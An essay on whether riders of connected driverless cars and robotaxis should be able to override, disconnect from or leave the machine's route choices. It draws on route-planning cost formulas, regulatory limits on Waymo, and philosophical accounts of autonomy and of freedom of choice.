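# Freedom of choice in connected automated systems: must users be able to override the machine or disconnect from it?

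## Who decides what in a connected driverless car

A connected driverless car drives itself while exchanging data and instructions with outside systems, which may belong to a taxi company, a map service, a road authority or nearby cars. A self-contained driverless car drives using only its own sensors, maps and computers. The operator of a connected system is whoever runs it and can send it instructions. For a robotaxi, a driverless car that people hail through an app, the operator is the taxi company.

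In *The Ethics of Driverless Cars* (2015), McBride contrasts a nearly self-contained car with a networked one. The first is Oxford University's RobotCar, a modified Nissan Leaf that navigated using cameras, lasers and its own maps of places it had driven through before. It used neither satellite navigation nor roadside beacons, though it could look things up on the internet as it drove. The networked car McBride describes could follow a fixed route that someone had programmed into it, under constant monitoring, and traffic controllers and police could intervene as well as the driver. McBride preferred the networked car, arguing that a car without a human driver needs all the outside information it can get.

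A common objection to connected driverless cars is that they take away a choice people ought to keep. Judging that objection requires knowing which choices a trip involves and who makes them now. The question already has some practical importance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Earlier that year, it had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Chinese companies run driverless taxis in China and Dubai, though still only inside designated areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*.

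### Three layers of driving decision

Researchers sort driving decisions into three layers. The strategic layer covers where to go, when, and by which route. The tactical layer covers behaviour in traffic, such as whether to overtake, when to signal, and whether to let a pedestrian cross. The operational layer covers steering, braking and accelerating. FAME, a European project that keeps a shared vocabulary for automated driving, describes this layer in *Operational driving task* (2025) in terms of split-second reactions, such as the tiny corrections that hold a car in its lane. The names "tactical" and "operational" come from the traffic psychologist John Michon (cited in Fossa, *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, 2024).

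Different people, or different pieces of software, make these decisions in different kinds of car:

| | Where to go and by which route | How to behave in traffic | How to steer and brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Driver, perhaps on an app's suggestion | Driver | Driver |
| Car with driver assistance | Driver | Driver; some cars change lanes under the driver's watch | Car, under the driver's watch |
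| Privately owned driverless car | Owner picks the destination; the car's software picks the route, within any settings the maker offers | Car | Car |
| Robotaxi | Rider picks the destination inside the operator's area; the operator's software picks the route from the roads that authorities permit | Car | Car |

"Car" here means software that engineers wrote. McBride argues that control the driver loses may pass to the developers who choose the program's rules.

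SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers, classifies driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a human must take over on request. Robotaxis are Level 4, so within set areas and conditions they need no human ready to take over.

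These levels don't cover the top layer. They grade the "dynamic driving task", which FAME's *Dynamic driving task* (2025) defines as the real-time operational and tactical functions, excluding trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints (the points a car passes through on the way). So the engineering definition of a driverless car doesn't determine who chooses the route. A Level 4 car could follow any route its rider dictated or ignore the rider's wishes about the route altogether.

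In an ordinary car the driver picks the route, even with a navigation app running. Fossa observes that people find it hard to question a machine's recommendation, but the app does not control the steering wheel, so its user can always turn the other way. Driver assistance blurs this a little, because some cars can follow the navigation route by themselves while the driver watches. Global Times quotes a Chinese official as saying that in July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles in China had Level 2 functions and 34.2 percent of passenger vehicles had this route-following function, called "Navigate on Autopilot". The driver of such a car can still take the wheel. A driverless car, by contrast, drives the selected route without any further human action.

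Ownership matters too. Fossa's analysis assumes the user owns the car, and Fossa grants that shared vehicles would raise different problems. An owner might set preferences, such as no toll roads, and keep them for years, while a robotaxi rider might spend only twenty minutes in a car that somebody else configured.

### One trip from start to finish

A robotaxi passenger's largest decision is where to go, but others limit that choice. Each operator sets a service area and refuses trips to addresses outside it. In Los Angeles, Waymo's area covered about 210 square miles before it expanded on 3 November 2026 to include Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Riders still could not travel to or from the city's main airport, where Waymo was in talks with airport officials.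 Public authorities therefore also help decide where riders can go, and some want more control. Local officials in San Diego have asked the state for more power over when and where robotaxis may run.

Once the app accepts the address, the software needs a route. A route planner typically treats the road network as a web of junctions joined by stretches of road, and assigns each stretch a cost. In a simple version the cost is a weighted sum:

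cost = (*a* × minutes) + (*b* × energy) + (*c* × toll)

Programmers set the weights *a*, *b* and *c* in advance. Roads on which the car may not drive are excluded before the search starts. The planner then adds up the stretches along each possible route and selects the route with the lowest total. Fossa describes the same procedure as choosing the route that does best on the parameters programmers have selected to represent constraints and costs.

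An invented example shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose a minute, a kilowatt-hour and a dollar of toll each count for one point.

| Route | Minutes | Energy (kWh) | Toll ($) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 18 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| Toll tunnel | 15 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| City streets | 26 | 3 | 0 | 29 |

The car takes the freeway. If the operator halves the weight on tolls, the tunnel's cost falls to 21 and the car takes the tunnel instead, although road conditions haven't changed. If someone removes freeways from the list of permitted roads, the car takes the tunnel at its original cost of 24. If the woman prefers the city streets for the view, the formula has no term for that. She can affect the route only if the operator gives her a setting or lets her add a stop on the way she prefers.

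The operator, by contrast, can change the weights and the list of roads for the whole fleet. Mynet Finans' *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026), a Turkish explainer for general readers and not a technical authority, says the software accounts for factors including live traffic, roadworks, school zones and junctions that are difficult for the car. It adds that some companies deliberately leave out motorways or complicated left turns at first, so a ride can take a few minutes longer than with a human driver.

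A public authority can also cut the list of roads. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles amended Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and the department regarded this as part of a pattern that earlier fixes had not corrected. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department has no authority outside California, but Waymo thought it prudent to withdraw its cars from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. Riders in Los Angeles and Phoenix therefore both went by surface streets, and they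 could not have told from the ride whether the regulator or the operator had made that decision.

Once the route is selected and the car sets off, the software controls the tactical and operational layers. The woman may be able to change her destination on the way or ask the car to pull over, if the operator has built in those functions. Police can intervene during the drive by traditional means. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to force it to slow down.

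The route can change during the trip. When reports of a crash or a jam arrive over the network, the planner rates the affected stretches lower and searches again from the car's current position. If another route now rates highest, the car switches to it. Whoever supplies the data therefore has some influence over the route without giving any order. A road authority that reports a street as closed, for example, has in effect removed it from the planner's options. Fossa also discusses centralized traffic management, a stronger arrangement in which one system would spread cars across the whole road network to limit congestion and energy use. The car might then change route for the benefit of other drivers, and Fossa notes that fine-grained control by users would substantially limit what such a system could achieve.

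A driverless car that gets stuck, say behind a lorry unloading in a narrow street, can call on remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise or instruct it. They might confirm that the car may cross a solid line, but the car still steers itself. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes. SAE International added both terms to its standard in 2021, and *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an SAE International interview on the revision, lists this among the more important changes. When the car cannot continue, for example because help does not come or does not work, it brings itself to a safe stop, which regulators call a minimal risk condition. The term refers to a low risk of collision, so the car may still leave the rider somewhere she does not want to be.

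### Override, disconnect, exit and delegation

People who complain that they cannot "switch the thing off" may mean that they cannot override it, disconnect it or exit. Overriding a machine means replacing its decision with one's own while the system keeps running. A driver who turns left when the navigation app has suggested right overrides the app, which then works out a new route. Disconnecting a device means cutting it off from the network, so that outsiders can neither instruct it nor read its data. A phone in flight mode is disconnected but can still take photographs. Exit means ceasing to use the system and reaching the same end by other means, as a shopper does by leaving the self-checkout and queuing for the cashier.

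Delegation means choosing to hand a decision to a machine, with or without the power to take it back. People also delegate to each other. A diner who asks the waiter to bring whatever is good tonight can change her mind only until the kitchen starts cooking. A passenger who books a robotaxi delegates the choice of route, assuming she had a real choice about booking. Whether she can take that decision back at the next junction depends on how the operator designed the car.

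A user can have one of these powers without having the others. The clearest example is a rider who can stop the car but not steer it. Asking the car to pull over is a narrow override, since it changes only the decision to keep going. CBS News reported that Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo car in May 2026 when it drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade saw the signs and lights, and he says the car sped up. It eventually pulled off the highway into a residential neighbourhood. A stop at the wrong moment would have left the couple in the construction zone, when they needed to be able to steer out of it.

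Disconnecting can do even less for the rider. A self-contained car like RobotCar would keep driving because it never relied on a network. A robotaxi whose operator requires a live link may stop safely if it loses that link, so the rider would have blocked all outside instructions but would be stopped at the kerb. Even if the car kept going, she would not regain control of the route. The car would follow its last plan, with the same weights in the formula and no updates on the traffic ahead.

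Exit often depends on an override. A passenger who wants to walk the rest of the way first needs the power to stop the car and a safe place for it to stop. Exit also depends on having another way to travel. The woman can take a bus to her sister's if she gets out in the middle of a city, but on the edge of the service area at two in the morning, she may be free to get out and still have no way to finish the trip.

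## The argument that the connected car takes away a choice

People who object to connected driverless cars tend to mix two complaints. They dislike sitting in a car that ignores their wishes about the route, and they dislike the thought that strangers could send it somewhere else. Written out in steps, the complaint about the route looks like this:

1. A driver who gets a route from a navigation app can take a different one.
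2. A driverless car turns the computed route into movement, with no further human act in between.
3. The person inside has no means of departing from that route.
4. Being able to depart from a route matters morally.
5. So driverless cars must keep an override, or at least a way for the user to disconnect them.

Fossa's paper on automated route planning comes closest to being a single source for these steps. It supports the first four, with some qualifications, but does not go as far as the fifth.

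None of the first four steps involves a network. A self-contained car would also turn a route it computed into movement, so the argument, if it works, applies to that car too. With a connected car, people outside it can also change where it goes.

### The driver with a navigation app

Step 1 is true, but it is less clear how much the freedom to ignore the app is worth in practice. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes (2010), in *Can we make sense of the notion of trustworthy technology?*, ask whether people can properly trust a machine or can only judge it reliable. Fossa retells their fictional case of a driver who leaves the planning to a navigator whose criteria don't match her changing needs. She follows its recommendation onto a road she would not have picked, and the route disrupts her plans. She could have turned off at any junction, but she didn't know she had a reason to.

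On some accounts of trust, the trusted party must have certain kinds of motives, and Nickel and colleagues doubt that this sort of trust applies straightforwardly to machines. A navigation system can be very reliable at finding the quickest route even when its user no longer wants to take it.

Frischmann and Selinger (2018), whose work Fossa also discusses, classify navigators as "mind-extending technologies", tools to which people delegate mental tasks. They accept that navigators help people get around but list some less obvious drawbacks. A predicted arrival time can tempt drivers to go faster to beat it. Advertisers can target drivers by location. Drivers can also lose their navigation skills and their sense of where they are. This last drawback is the most relevant to step 1, because drivers who don't know the city are free to ignore the app but will struggle to find their way without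 it.

The driver does keep the chance to correct a mistake once she notices it. The woman in the story could turn round as soon as she realised where she was heading. A passenger in a car that offered no control over the route could notice the same mistake but could not correct it.

### What the rider loses, according to Fossa

Step 2 is nearly true by definition, since a driverless car that didn't carry out its route would not be driving. Fossa regards this move from advice to execution as the important novelty. He says it "considerably" reduces the user's possibility of choosing otherwise, which is weaker than saying it removes that possibility.

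He also thinks the change can increase people's autonomy. A rider who doesn't have to find the way can spend the time on something she cares about more. Someone going to a hospital for the first time can get there without worrying about a wrong turn. The car also has better information about jams and closed streets than a driver does, so a person who only wants to arrive quickly may be more likely to do so if she leaves the route to the software.

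Many people want more from a route than speed, though, and Fossa's cases show how the software can fail to account for their reasons. A car might take a road where cameras or sensors collect data about the rider, who never agreed to this and may never find out. An operator might also plan routes to bring likely customers past particular shops. Some riders would welcome that and others would find it manipulative, especially if it exploited their psychological weaknesses. Rubel and colleagues (2021) call pressure of that kind an "affective challenge" to autonomy.

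An obvious remedy is a menu of preferences that lets riders tell the car to avoid monitored roads or refuse routes planned around advertising. Fossa favours such menus, provided that the public can get reliable information about which roads are monitored, but he thinks they can help only in part. A woman might tell the car to avoid a district she considers unsafe, then one night urgently need to reach a hospital when the quickest way is through that district. Or she might generally be happy for her shopping habits to influence her routes, but not when she is late for work or has done her shopping the day before. If she were driving, she would act on these reasons as they came up, but with a menu she has to foresee them. Fossa therefore expects some mismatch between the settings and what riders want to remain a lasting condition of the technology, however many settings designers add.

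These cases are hypothetical, and Fossa doesn't estimate how often they would occur. Frequency matters because a mismatch every week would be a good reason to redesign the car, but one a year would only be an irritation. His strongest examples also count against stored settings more than against driverless cars as such. The woman on her way to hospital needs to be able to tell the car "go through it tonight", and a designer could add that option.

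### A premise that designers can make false

Step 3, that the person inside cannot depart from the route, is a claim about particular products. An operator that lets riders change their destination or pull over could also offer them several routes on a screen.

Even a modest function can give a rider a lot of control. Suppose the woman from the earlier example, who preferred the city streets for their view, can use her app to add points along the way. The planner must then find the best route, by its usual criteria, that passes through her points in order. One point on a riverside street rules out taking the freeway the whole way. If she adds enough points, close enough together, only one sensible route remains, and she has overridden the planner by choosing it herself. The operator can still frustrate her by limiting the number of points, making the car halt at each one, or keeping her favourite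 street off the list of permitted roads.

A passenger in an ordinary taxi can influence the route by asking the driver to take the bridge, even though the driver may refuse and she can't grab the wheel. A robotaxi that accepts the same request gives her about as much influence. One that can't accept it takes that influence away, but the fault lies in the design of the app, since automation doesn't require removing it.

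The choices a connected car allows can also change after purchase. McBride (2018), in *Driverless cars could offer governments new forms of control*, points out that such a car receives software updates and signals that adjust its behaviour. A function that lets riders pick their own streets could therefore suddenly disappear.

### McBride for and against connection

That article seems at odds with McBride's 2015 paper, which attacked the self-contained car, but McBride wrote both. The Conversation published the article first, and the Independent's reprint identifies its author as Neil McBride of De Montfort University. Both works organise the ethics of driverless cars around the same six concepts: autonomy, community, transparency, identity, value and empathy.

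In the 2015 paper, McBride argues that when engineers build a car that depends on nothing outside itself, the machine gains autonomy. The occupant loses skills, including the ability to navigate, and becomes "an object to be moved around". McBride's remedy is "much more connection", with links to everything from weather services to central control systems. He doesn't think the risk of hacking justifies isolating the car, and recommends building strong communities that can resist attacks together.

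This reasoning has a gap. Weather reports and traffic signals give the car more information, but they give the passenger nothing to do and no say in the route. Even in a well-connected car, she could be just as much an object to be moved around.

In the 2018 article, McBride warns that these links will let manufacturers and authorities stop a car, bar it from certain streets or shut it down. They could reroute it to ease a jam or clear the road for a dignitary, or take its occupants to particular shops or to a police station. An insurer might give ten minutes' notice that cover was ending and then halt the car. In a dictatorship, officials could stop people from reaching a demonstration or a church.

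These are predictions about what connection would make possible, and McBride cites no case of an authority doing any of it. He also exaggerates the freedom of the past when he calls ordinary car trips private and anonymous, since cars have number plates and most drivers carry phones. But his basic point, that someone who can send a car a new route can send it one its occupant doesn't want, doesn't depend on that exaggeration.

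The two works are partly compatible. In 2018, McBride still thinks driverless cars need connection, since he calls centrally managed systems essential for their safety. The 2015 paper says that smart transport should work with hierarchical systems without compromising freedom and democratic rights. Someone could consistently hold that driverless cars need outside links, that those links give some people power over others, and that the public should therefore decide who may use that power and for what.

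But the two works conflict in tone and in some of their content. In 2015, McBride includes central control systems among the connections worth having, and mentions intervention by police and traffic controllers without alarm. In 2018, he treats such intervention as the danger. His emphasis on hacking also shifts, from attacks on a single car to an attack that could bring down a whole city's traffic system. Letting a car take in information about weather and traffic while rejecting most outside orders could ease the conflict, but McBride doesn't propose this. He also doesn't propose letting occupants disconnect, which would bring back something like the isolated car he had criticised three years earlier.

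### Crawford on driving as a skill

The political philosopher and motorcycle mechanic Matthew Crawford has a different reason for caring about step 4. In *Why We Drive* (2020), he treats driving as a skilled activity that is good in itself. Crawford (2023) says in an interview with UnHerd that a bicycle becomes almost an extension of the rider's body. He thinks a simple, light car with plenty of feedback from the road can do something similar.

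Crawford connects this skill with politics. In a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes, he says that what is at stake is less a legal right than a disposition to find one's way "by the exercise of one's own powers". He thinks democracy depends on people who can govern their own behaviour and presume that others can too. One of his examples is a Roman junction at rush hour, which looks chaotic but works because drivers pay close attention and anticipate each other. He also admires London's taxi drivers, who memorise 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross, according to Appleyard (2020), in *The freedom of driving*.

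This explains more fully than anything in Fossa why the freedom to choose a road might matter, but it gives little support to a route override. A passenger who tells her car to take the bridge exercises no driving skill, and someone following a navigation app has already given up much of the skill that the taxi drivers have. Crawford admits that he uses GPS all the time, although he thinks it makes people turn their brains off. His argument supports being allowed to drive by hand. He can accept driverless cars too, and says he would sometimes want one as an option.

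Crawford also objects to remote control. He thinks people want a car that nobody can disable from a distance, because they don't want to depend on a bureaucracy behind the machine. That would be a reason to let owners disconnect their cars even if they never cared about the route.

Reviewers have found weak points in the book. Appleyard, who is largely sympathetic, grants that it is reasonable to make cars as safe as possible. Daramus (2021) thinks Crawford underplays the environmental impact of driving. A more basic difficulty is that many people can't drive at all. A blind person can't exercise skill by driving, but a driverless car might let her travel alone for the first time.

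### Why the European principle of autonomy points two ways

The same difficulty appears in the most prominent European attempt to write autonomy into guidance for these cars, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The report, by 14 experts appointed by the European Commission, sets out eight ethical principles and 20 recommendations. Under its principle of autonomy, designers should protect and promote people's "capacity to decide about their movements" and, more generally, protect their capacity to set their own standards and ends, so that people with different ideas of a good life can pursue them.

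Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, show that these two demands favour different kinds of car. Santoni de Sio had also been the expert group's rapporteur. If autonomy means deciding about one's movements, the driver should keep some control over the driving. Decisions such as how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to give way at a crossing reflect a driver's care for others, and a car that makes them by itself bypasses her moral judgement. This reasoning favours conditional automation, where the human and the system share control.

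If autonomy means pursuing a good life, full automation looks better. It could give independent transport to people who can't drive because of disability or old age, and it could free everyone else's travel time. Both benefits are lost if the car needs a human on standby, because people who can't drive would usually make poor backup drivers, and someone who has to watch the road can't do other things. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, calls the result a conflict of autonomies. Santoni de Sio and Fossa add that full automation also detracts from the good life for people who get real pleasure and meaning from driving.

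The conflict is much milder for the choice of route. Santoni de Sio and Fossa mention routes when they discuss what drivers might lose, but they classify route choice as part of the strategic layer, which they link to the good life. A blind passenger needs full automation of the steering and braking, but she can still tell a car with no steering wheel to avoid a certain street. The main argument for removing manual control therefore does not support removing people's choice of route.

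Santoni de Sio and Fossa also describe a third level of autonomy, people's power to influence transport policy. Some choices affect others too much to leave to each user, such as how a car should distribute risk when it can't avoid a crash, and they suggest that a representative public body should settle these. They cite the social scientist David Collingridge's example of officials who asked citizens where a new road should go but never whether they needed it. Similarly, a robotaxi app could offer many routes but give riders no influence over which streets the operator leaves out.

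### Why train passengers don't complain

Train passengers can't change their route either, because railway staff decide which line the train takes, yet hardly anyone calls the passengers unfree. If it were wrong in itself to leave passengers unable to change route, railways would be wronging them too. So if the driverless car is more troubling, there must be another reason.

The rails don't explain it, since bus passengers can't change the route either, even though a bus has a steering wheel. Frequent stops don't explain it either, since people accept long flights that they can't leave until landing.

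Railways publish their routes, so a passenger who boards the 9.14 knows where it goes and chose the route when she chose the train. A driverless car, by contrast, works out a route for each trip and may change it on the way without telling her why. The presence of other passengers also gives a train passenger some protection. A railway that wanted to take her past a certain shop, or to a police station, would have to take everyone else on the train there too, and they would notice. A car with one person in it is easy to divert, and possibly nobody but that person would ever know.

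Train passengers have no power to deviate from the route. If a railway could detach a single compartment and send it down a branch line whenever an official asked, they would lose none of that power, but they would have a serious new grievance, because someone could now decide where each of them in particular ended up. Philosophers call it domination when one person is subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if nobody ever uses that power.

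Habit also explains some of the unease. Drivers are used to choosing their streets and notice when they can't, but that is weak evidence that anyone has wronged them. A person who switches from the bus to a robotaxi doesn't lose this choice, because she never had it on the bus, and she may be glad of a ride to her door.

The comparison suggests that step 4 is too broad. Being unable to deviate matters most when someone else, particularly someone with different interests, can set or change a rider's route without her agreement. Even without an override, a robotaxi would be much more like a train if it showed its route before departure, asked the rider before making any change not required by roadworks or an emergency, and didn't let officials divert her at their discretion.

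### From valuable to required

Even if a say in the route is valuable, as Fossa's hospital case suggests, it doesn't follow that every driverless car must offer one. A train passenger might value being able to open the doors between stations, especially when the train stops behind her own house, but most people think the railway is right to keep them locked.

To reach step 5, it is not enough to show that the choice has value. The loss must be serious, the proposed power must repair it and be worth the burden it puts on other people, and there must be no easier remedy.

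Disconnecting the car doesn't give the rider back a say in the route, so the case for disconnecting has to rest on the power of outsiders, which worries Crawford and, in later work, McBride.

An override does better, but it helps in only some of Fossa's cases. It would let the woman hurry through the district she normally avoids, but a rider who doesn't know that her road is monitored has no reason to use an override and needs to be told about the monitoring. When an operator plans routes around advertising, a rule requiring consent would protect riders better than expecting each of them to spot the detour and cancel it.

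Fossa accepts that autonomy may sometimes have to give way to the benefits of centralized traffic management. He and his colleagues had earlier developed a method for deciding, function by function, whether the user should keep control. This is more useful than a single verdict on the whole car, since users might keep the ability to pull over but not to enter a street that firefighters have closed.

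None of the 20 recommendations by the European experts, Bonnefon and colleagues, requires a route override either, although Fossa says the body of their report recommends supporting users in choosing routes. The experts ask for forms of consent that go beyond "take-it-or-leave-it", and for a public informed enough to question driverless cars, negotiate how they are used, or refrain from using them.

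Refraining from using a connected car is a real choice only for people who can travel some other way. Someone who can drive her own car or catch a bus loses little when a robotaxi won't take her down her favourite street. Crawford worries about talk of outlawing human drivers to make the roads easier for driverless cars. If human driving were outlawed and every robotaxi operator refused to use that street, the passenger could no longer go down it by car.

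## What freedom loses when an option disappears

If a robotaxi operator bars its cars from a street that one of its riders has never wanted to go down, her trips don't change. Whether she has lost any freedom depends on why unused options are worth having, and economists and philosophers disagree about that. Some of their answers support an override, some a way to disconnect, and some only a way to leave.

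### Counting the options

Economists usually judge a choice by what the person ends up with. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows what this leaves out by imagining Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By the usual method, Jill is as well off if engineering is her only option as she is if she picks it from a wide range of careers. Most people would say that the wider range makes her freer.

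Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by freedom alone, whatever the options are good for. Let *X* be the finite set of all possible options. An opportunity set is any non-empty selection from *X*, such as the routes open to one driver. Write *A* ≽ *B* if set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, *A* ≻ *B* if it offers more, and *A* ~ *B* if they offer the same. The ranking must be transitive, and it must satisfy three axioms:

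- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** {*x*} ~ {*y*} for all *x* and *y*. People with only one option each have equal freedom of choice, however good or bad the options are.
- **Strict monotonicity:** if *x* ≠ *y*, then {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
- **Independence:** if *x* is in neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*x*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*x*}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or taking it away from both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

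The only ranking that satisfies all of this is the one in which *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many options as *B*. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call it a "naive principle".

An example with four different roads, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, shows how the axioms lead to that result. By indifference, {*a*} ~ {*c*}, and adding *b* to both sets gives {*a*, *b*} ~ {*b*, *c*}. By indifference again, {*b*} ~ {*d*}, and adding *c* gives {*b*, *c*} ~ {*c*, *d*}. So {*a*, *b*} ~ {*c*, *d*}, which means that any two pairs of roads offer equal freedom. Similar steps work for larger sets. Monotonicity ranks bigger sets higher. Since {*a*, *b*} ≻ {*a*}, adding *c* gives {*a*, *b*, *c*} ≻ {*a*, *c*}.

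A driver who can reach 40 destinations by 3 routes each has 120 options. If she replaces her car with a driverless one that lets her choose the destination but not the route, she has 40. Her neighbour, who can't drive and has no other transport, goes from 0 to 40 when he buys the same car. (The theorem covers only non-empty sets, but *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan 2012) extends such rankings by placing the empty set below all others.) The driver has lost freedom and her neighbour has gained some, and both now have the same amount.

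The theorem only ranks sets of options by how much freedom they offer, so we can't subtract the 40 options gained from the 80 lost and conclude that freedom has shrunk overall. A set of 120 options ranks above a set of 40, but that doesn't mean it offers three times as much freedom.

The result also holds when some options are more valuable than others. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, gives each option a positive weight and compares the totals. She proves that all such weightings rank two sets the same way only when one set contains the other. If the software picks among the routes the driver used to have, her 40 remaining options were all among the original 120, so any positive weights show a loss, though it may be very small.

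### Lanes, duplicates and pointless detours

Counting options measures freedom poorly when the options are nearly the same. By indifference, the sets {left lane} and {river road} offer equal freedom, because each contains only one option. By independence, adding the right lane of the same motorway to both sets keeps them equal, so {left lane, right lane} offers as much freedom as {river road, right lane}. A driver who can only choose her lane on the motorway would then have as much freedom of choice as one who can choose between the motorway and the river road.

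In a passage that Klemisch-Ahlert quotes, Pattanaik and Xu attribute this problem to independence, which takes no account of how "close" options are to each other. The rule they proposed in 2000, as Ryan summarises it, sorts similar options into groups, makes the groups as large as possible, and counts them. If the driver's three routes to each place are all similar, she still has 40 groups, so by this rule she has lost nothing. If the freeway resembles the toll tunnel but the riverside street resembles neither, she has gone from 80 groups to 40.

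The formula can't determine which routes are similar. A commuter who only wants to arrive may find all three interchangeable, but a woman whose violent former husband lives on one of them will not.

Klemisch-Ahlert also proposes measuring the range of the options. She treats each option as a point in a space of characteristics, and a new one adds freedom only if it lies outside the shape that the existing points enclose. By this measure, a fourth route that blends the qualities of the other three adds no freedom. The measure also implies that a three-hour detour on the way to the supermarket adds freedom, which seems absurd.

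Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, have a better way to exclude the detour. They call an option essential if removing it would reduce freedom. One way to test this is to ask whether the option would be the best available under some reasonable set of preferences. The riverside street passes because a reasonable person might want the view. This is a good explanation of why a street can matter to someone who never uses it, since she could reasonably have wanted it and may want it one day.

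Puppe and Xu compare two sets of options by pooling them and counting how many essential options each set contributes, but this method can produce a circular ranking. Suppose a main road makes three back lanes pointless, but not two scenic roads. The three lanes rank above the two scenic roads by 3 to 2, and the scenic roads rank above the main road by 2 to 1. But the main road ranks above the three lanes by 1 to 0, because none of the lanes is essential when the main road is available. Puppe and Xu conclude that ranking freedom requires more information than this method uses.

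People may be unsure of their own wishes, which is a simpler reason to keep an option they don't use. Foster imagines that Jill might come to prefer teaching, which makes it useful to her now to have both careers open. Fossa's rider is in the same position if she suddenly needs to cross a district she normally avoids. But this makes the extra route valuable as insurance, which is worth less if the rider can get the same protection another way. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* goes further and argues that freedom of choice isn't valuable in itself, because the conditions it would have to meet lead to a contradiction. Even if that is right, an unused route can still be worth having for what it might make possible.

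### Having enough good options

The philosopher Joseph Raz asks whether a person has enough good options, rather than how many she has. In a 1986 passage, he names three conditions for being the author of one's own life: the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* (Danaher, 2019) uses this passage as a starting point.

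Raz uses two examples to show what makes a range of options inadequate. In the first, a man has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has food and can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. He has many options, but nothing important depends on any of them. In the second, a woman on a desert island is constantly hunted by a fierce animal. Her choices are far from trivial, but they are all about staying alive.

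Most choices of route are trivial compared with choosing a career. On Raz's account, the driver who goes from 120 options to 40 may lose no autonomy, because she can still get to work, to her friends and to the sea. Her neighbour may gain a great deal if he previously had to ask for a lift to see a doctor or apply for a job, because the car could make his inadequate range of options adequate.

One of Foster's results is similar. He keeps indifference but weakens the other two axioms, so that a new option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, and independence applies to adding options but not to removing them. The rankings that remain count options up to some number *k* and ignore any beyond it. Raz cares about quality as well as number, but on his view too, extra options eventually stop mattering. Nobody knows at what point this happens, so an operator could remove one street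 a month for ten years and correctly claim each time that riders still had enough. Danaher avoids this problem by treating Raz's conditions as matters of degree. Each additional option then adds some autonomy, although the gains shrink as the options multiply, so each removal takes some autonomy away.

More options can also leave people worse off. Gerald Dworkin, in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), points out that choosing takes time and effort, and that others can hold people responsible for what they could have chosen differently or pressure them to choose a certain way. All of this applies to a route override. If a car hits a cyclist on a street its passenger asked for, people will want to know why she asked. A controlling husband could insist that his wife take only the roads he approves of, which would be pointless if the car always picked the route.

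Psychologists have added the "paradox of choice", in which too many options can stop people from deciding at all. Danaher notes that experiments disagree about how strong this effect is. The paradox hardly counts against an override, since a rider who doesn't want to choose can leave the button alone. Blame and pressure are more serious, because people can face them over a power they never use. Still, Dworkin's argument shows only that some options are better left out, and it gives the operator no special right to decide which.

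### An operator who could reroute you but never does

Suppose two sisters each take 500 robotaxi rides a year. Anna's operator may change her route for any reason. Beth's operator may do so only for reasons on a published list, and a regulator checks its records and can fine it. Neither operator has ever changed a sister's route, and both serve the same streets, so counting the sisters' options would give the same result for each.

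Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) revived an old idea of freedom as the absence of domination. On this view Anna is less free, because she travels as she likes only because the operator lets her. The traditional example is a slave who remains unfree even if a kind master lets him do as he pleases all his life. Pettit is most persuasive when he describes how people in this position learn to flatter and keep quiet. If Anna is angry about a fare, she may hesitate to criticize the company in public.

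Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), think a person's freedom depends on what others would actually stop her from doing. They can agree that Anna is less free, but they explain this by the probability of interference and look at which combinations of actions are open to her. If the operator would probably punish critics, she can't both complain on Monday and ride to work undisturbed on Tuesday, even though she can do either alone. If the operator is very unlikely to interfere, she has lost very little. At one diversion in 10,000 rides, she would expect one every twenty years, and roadworks will inconvenience her far more often. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong enough to rule his neighbours but only wants to live quietly in the hills. He doesn't think the giant's strength makes the neighbours any less free.

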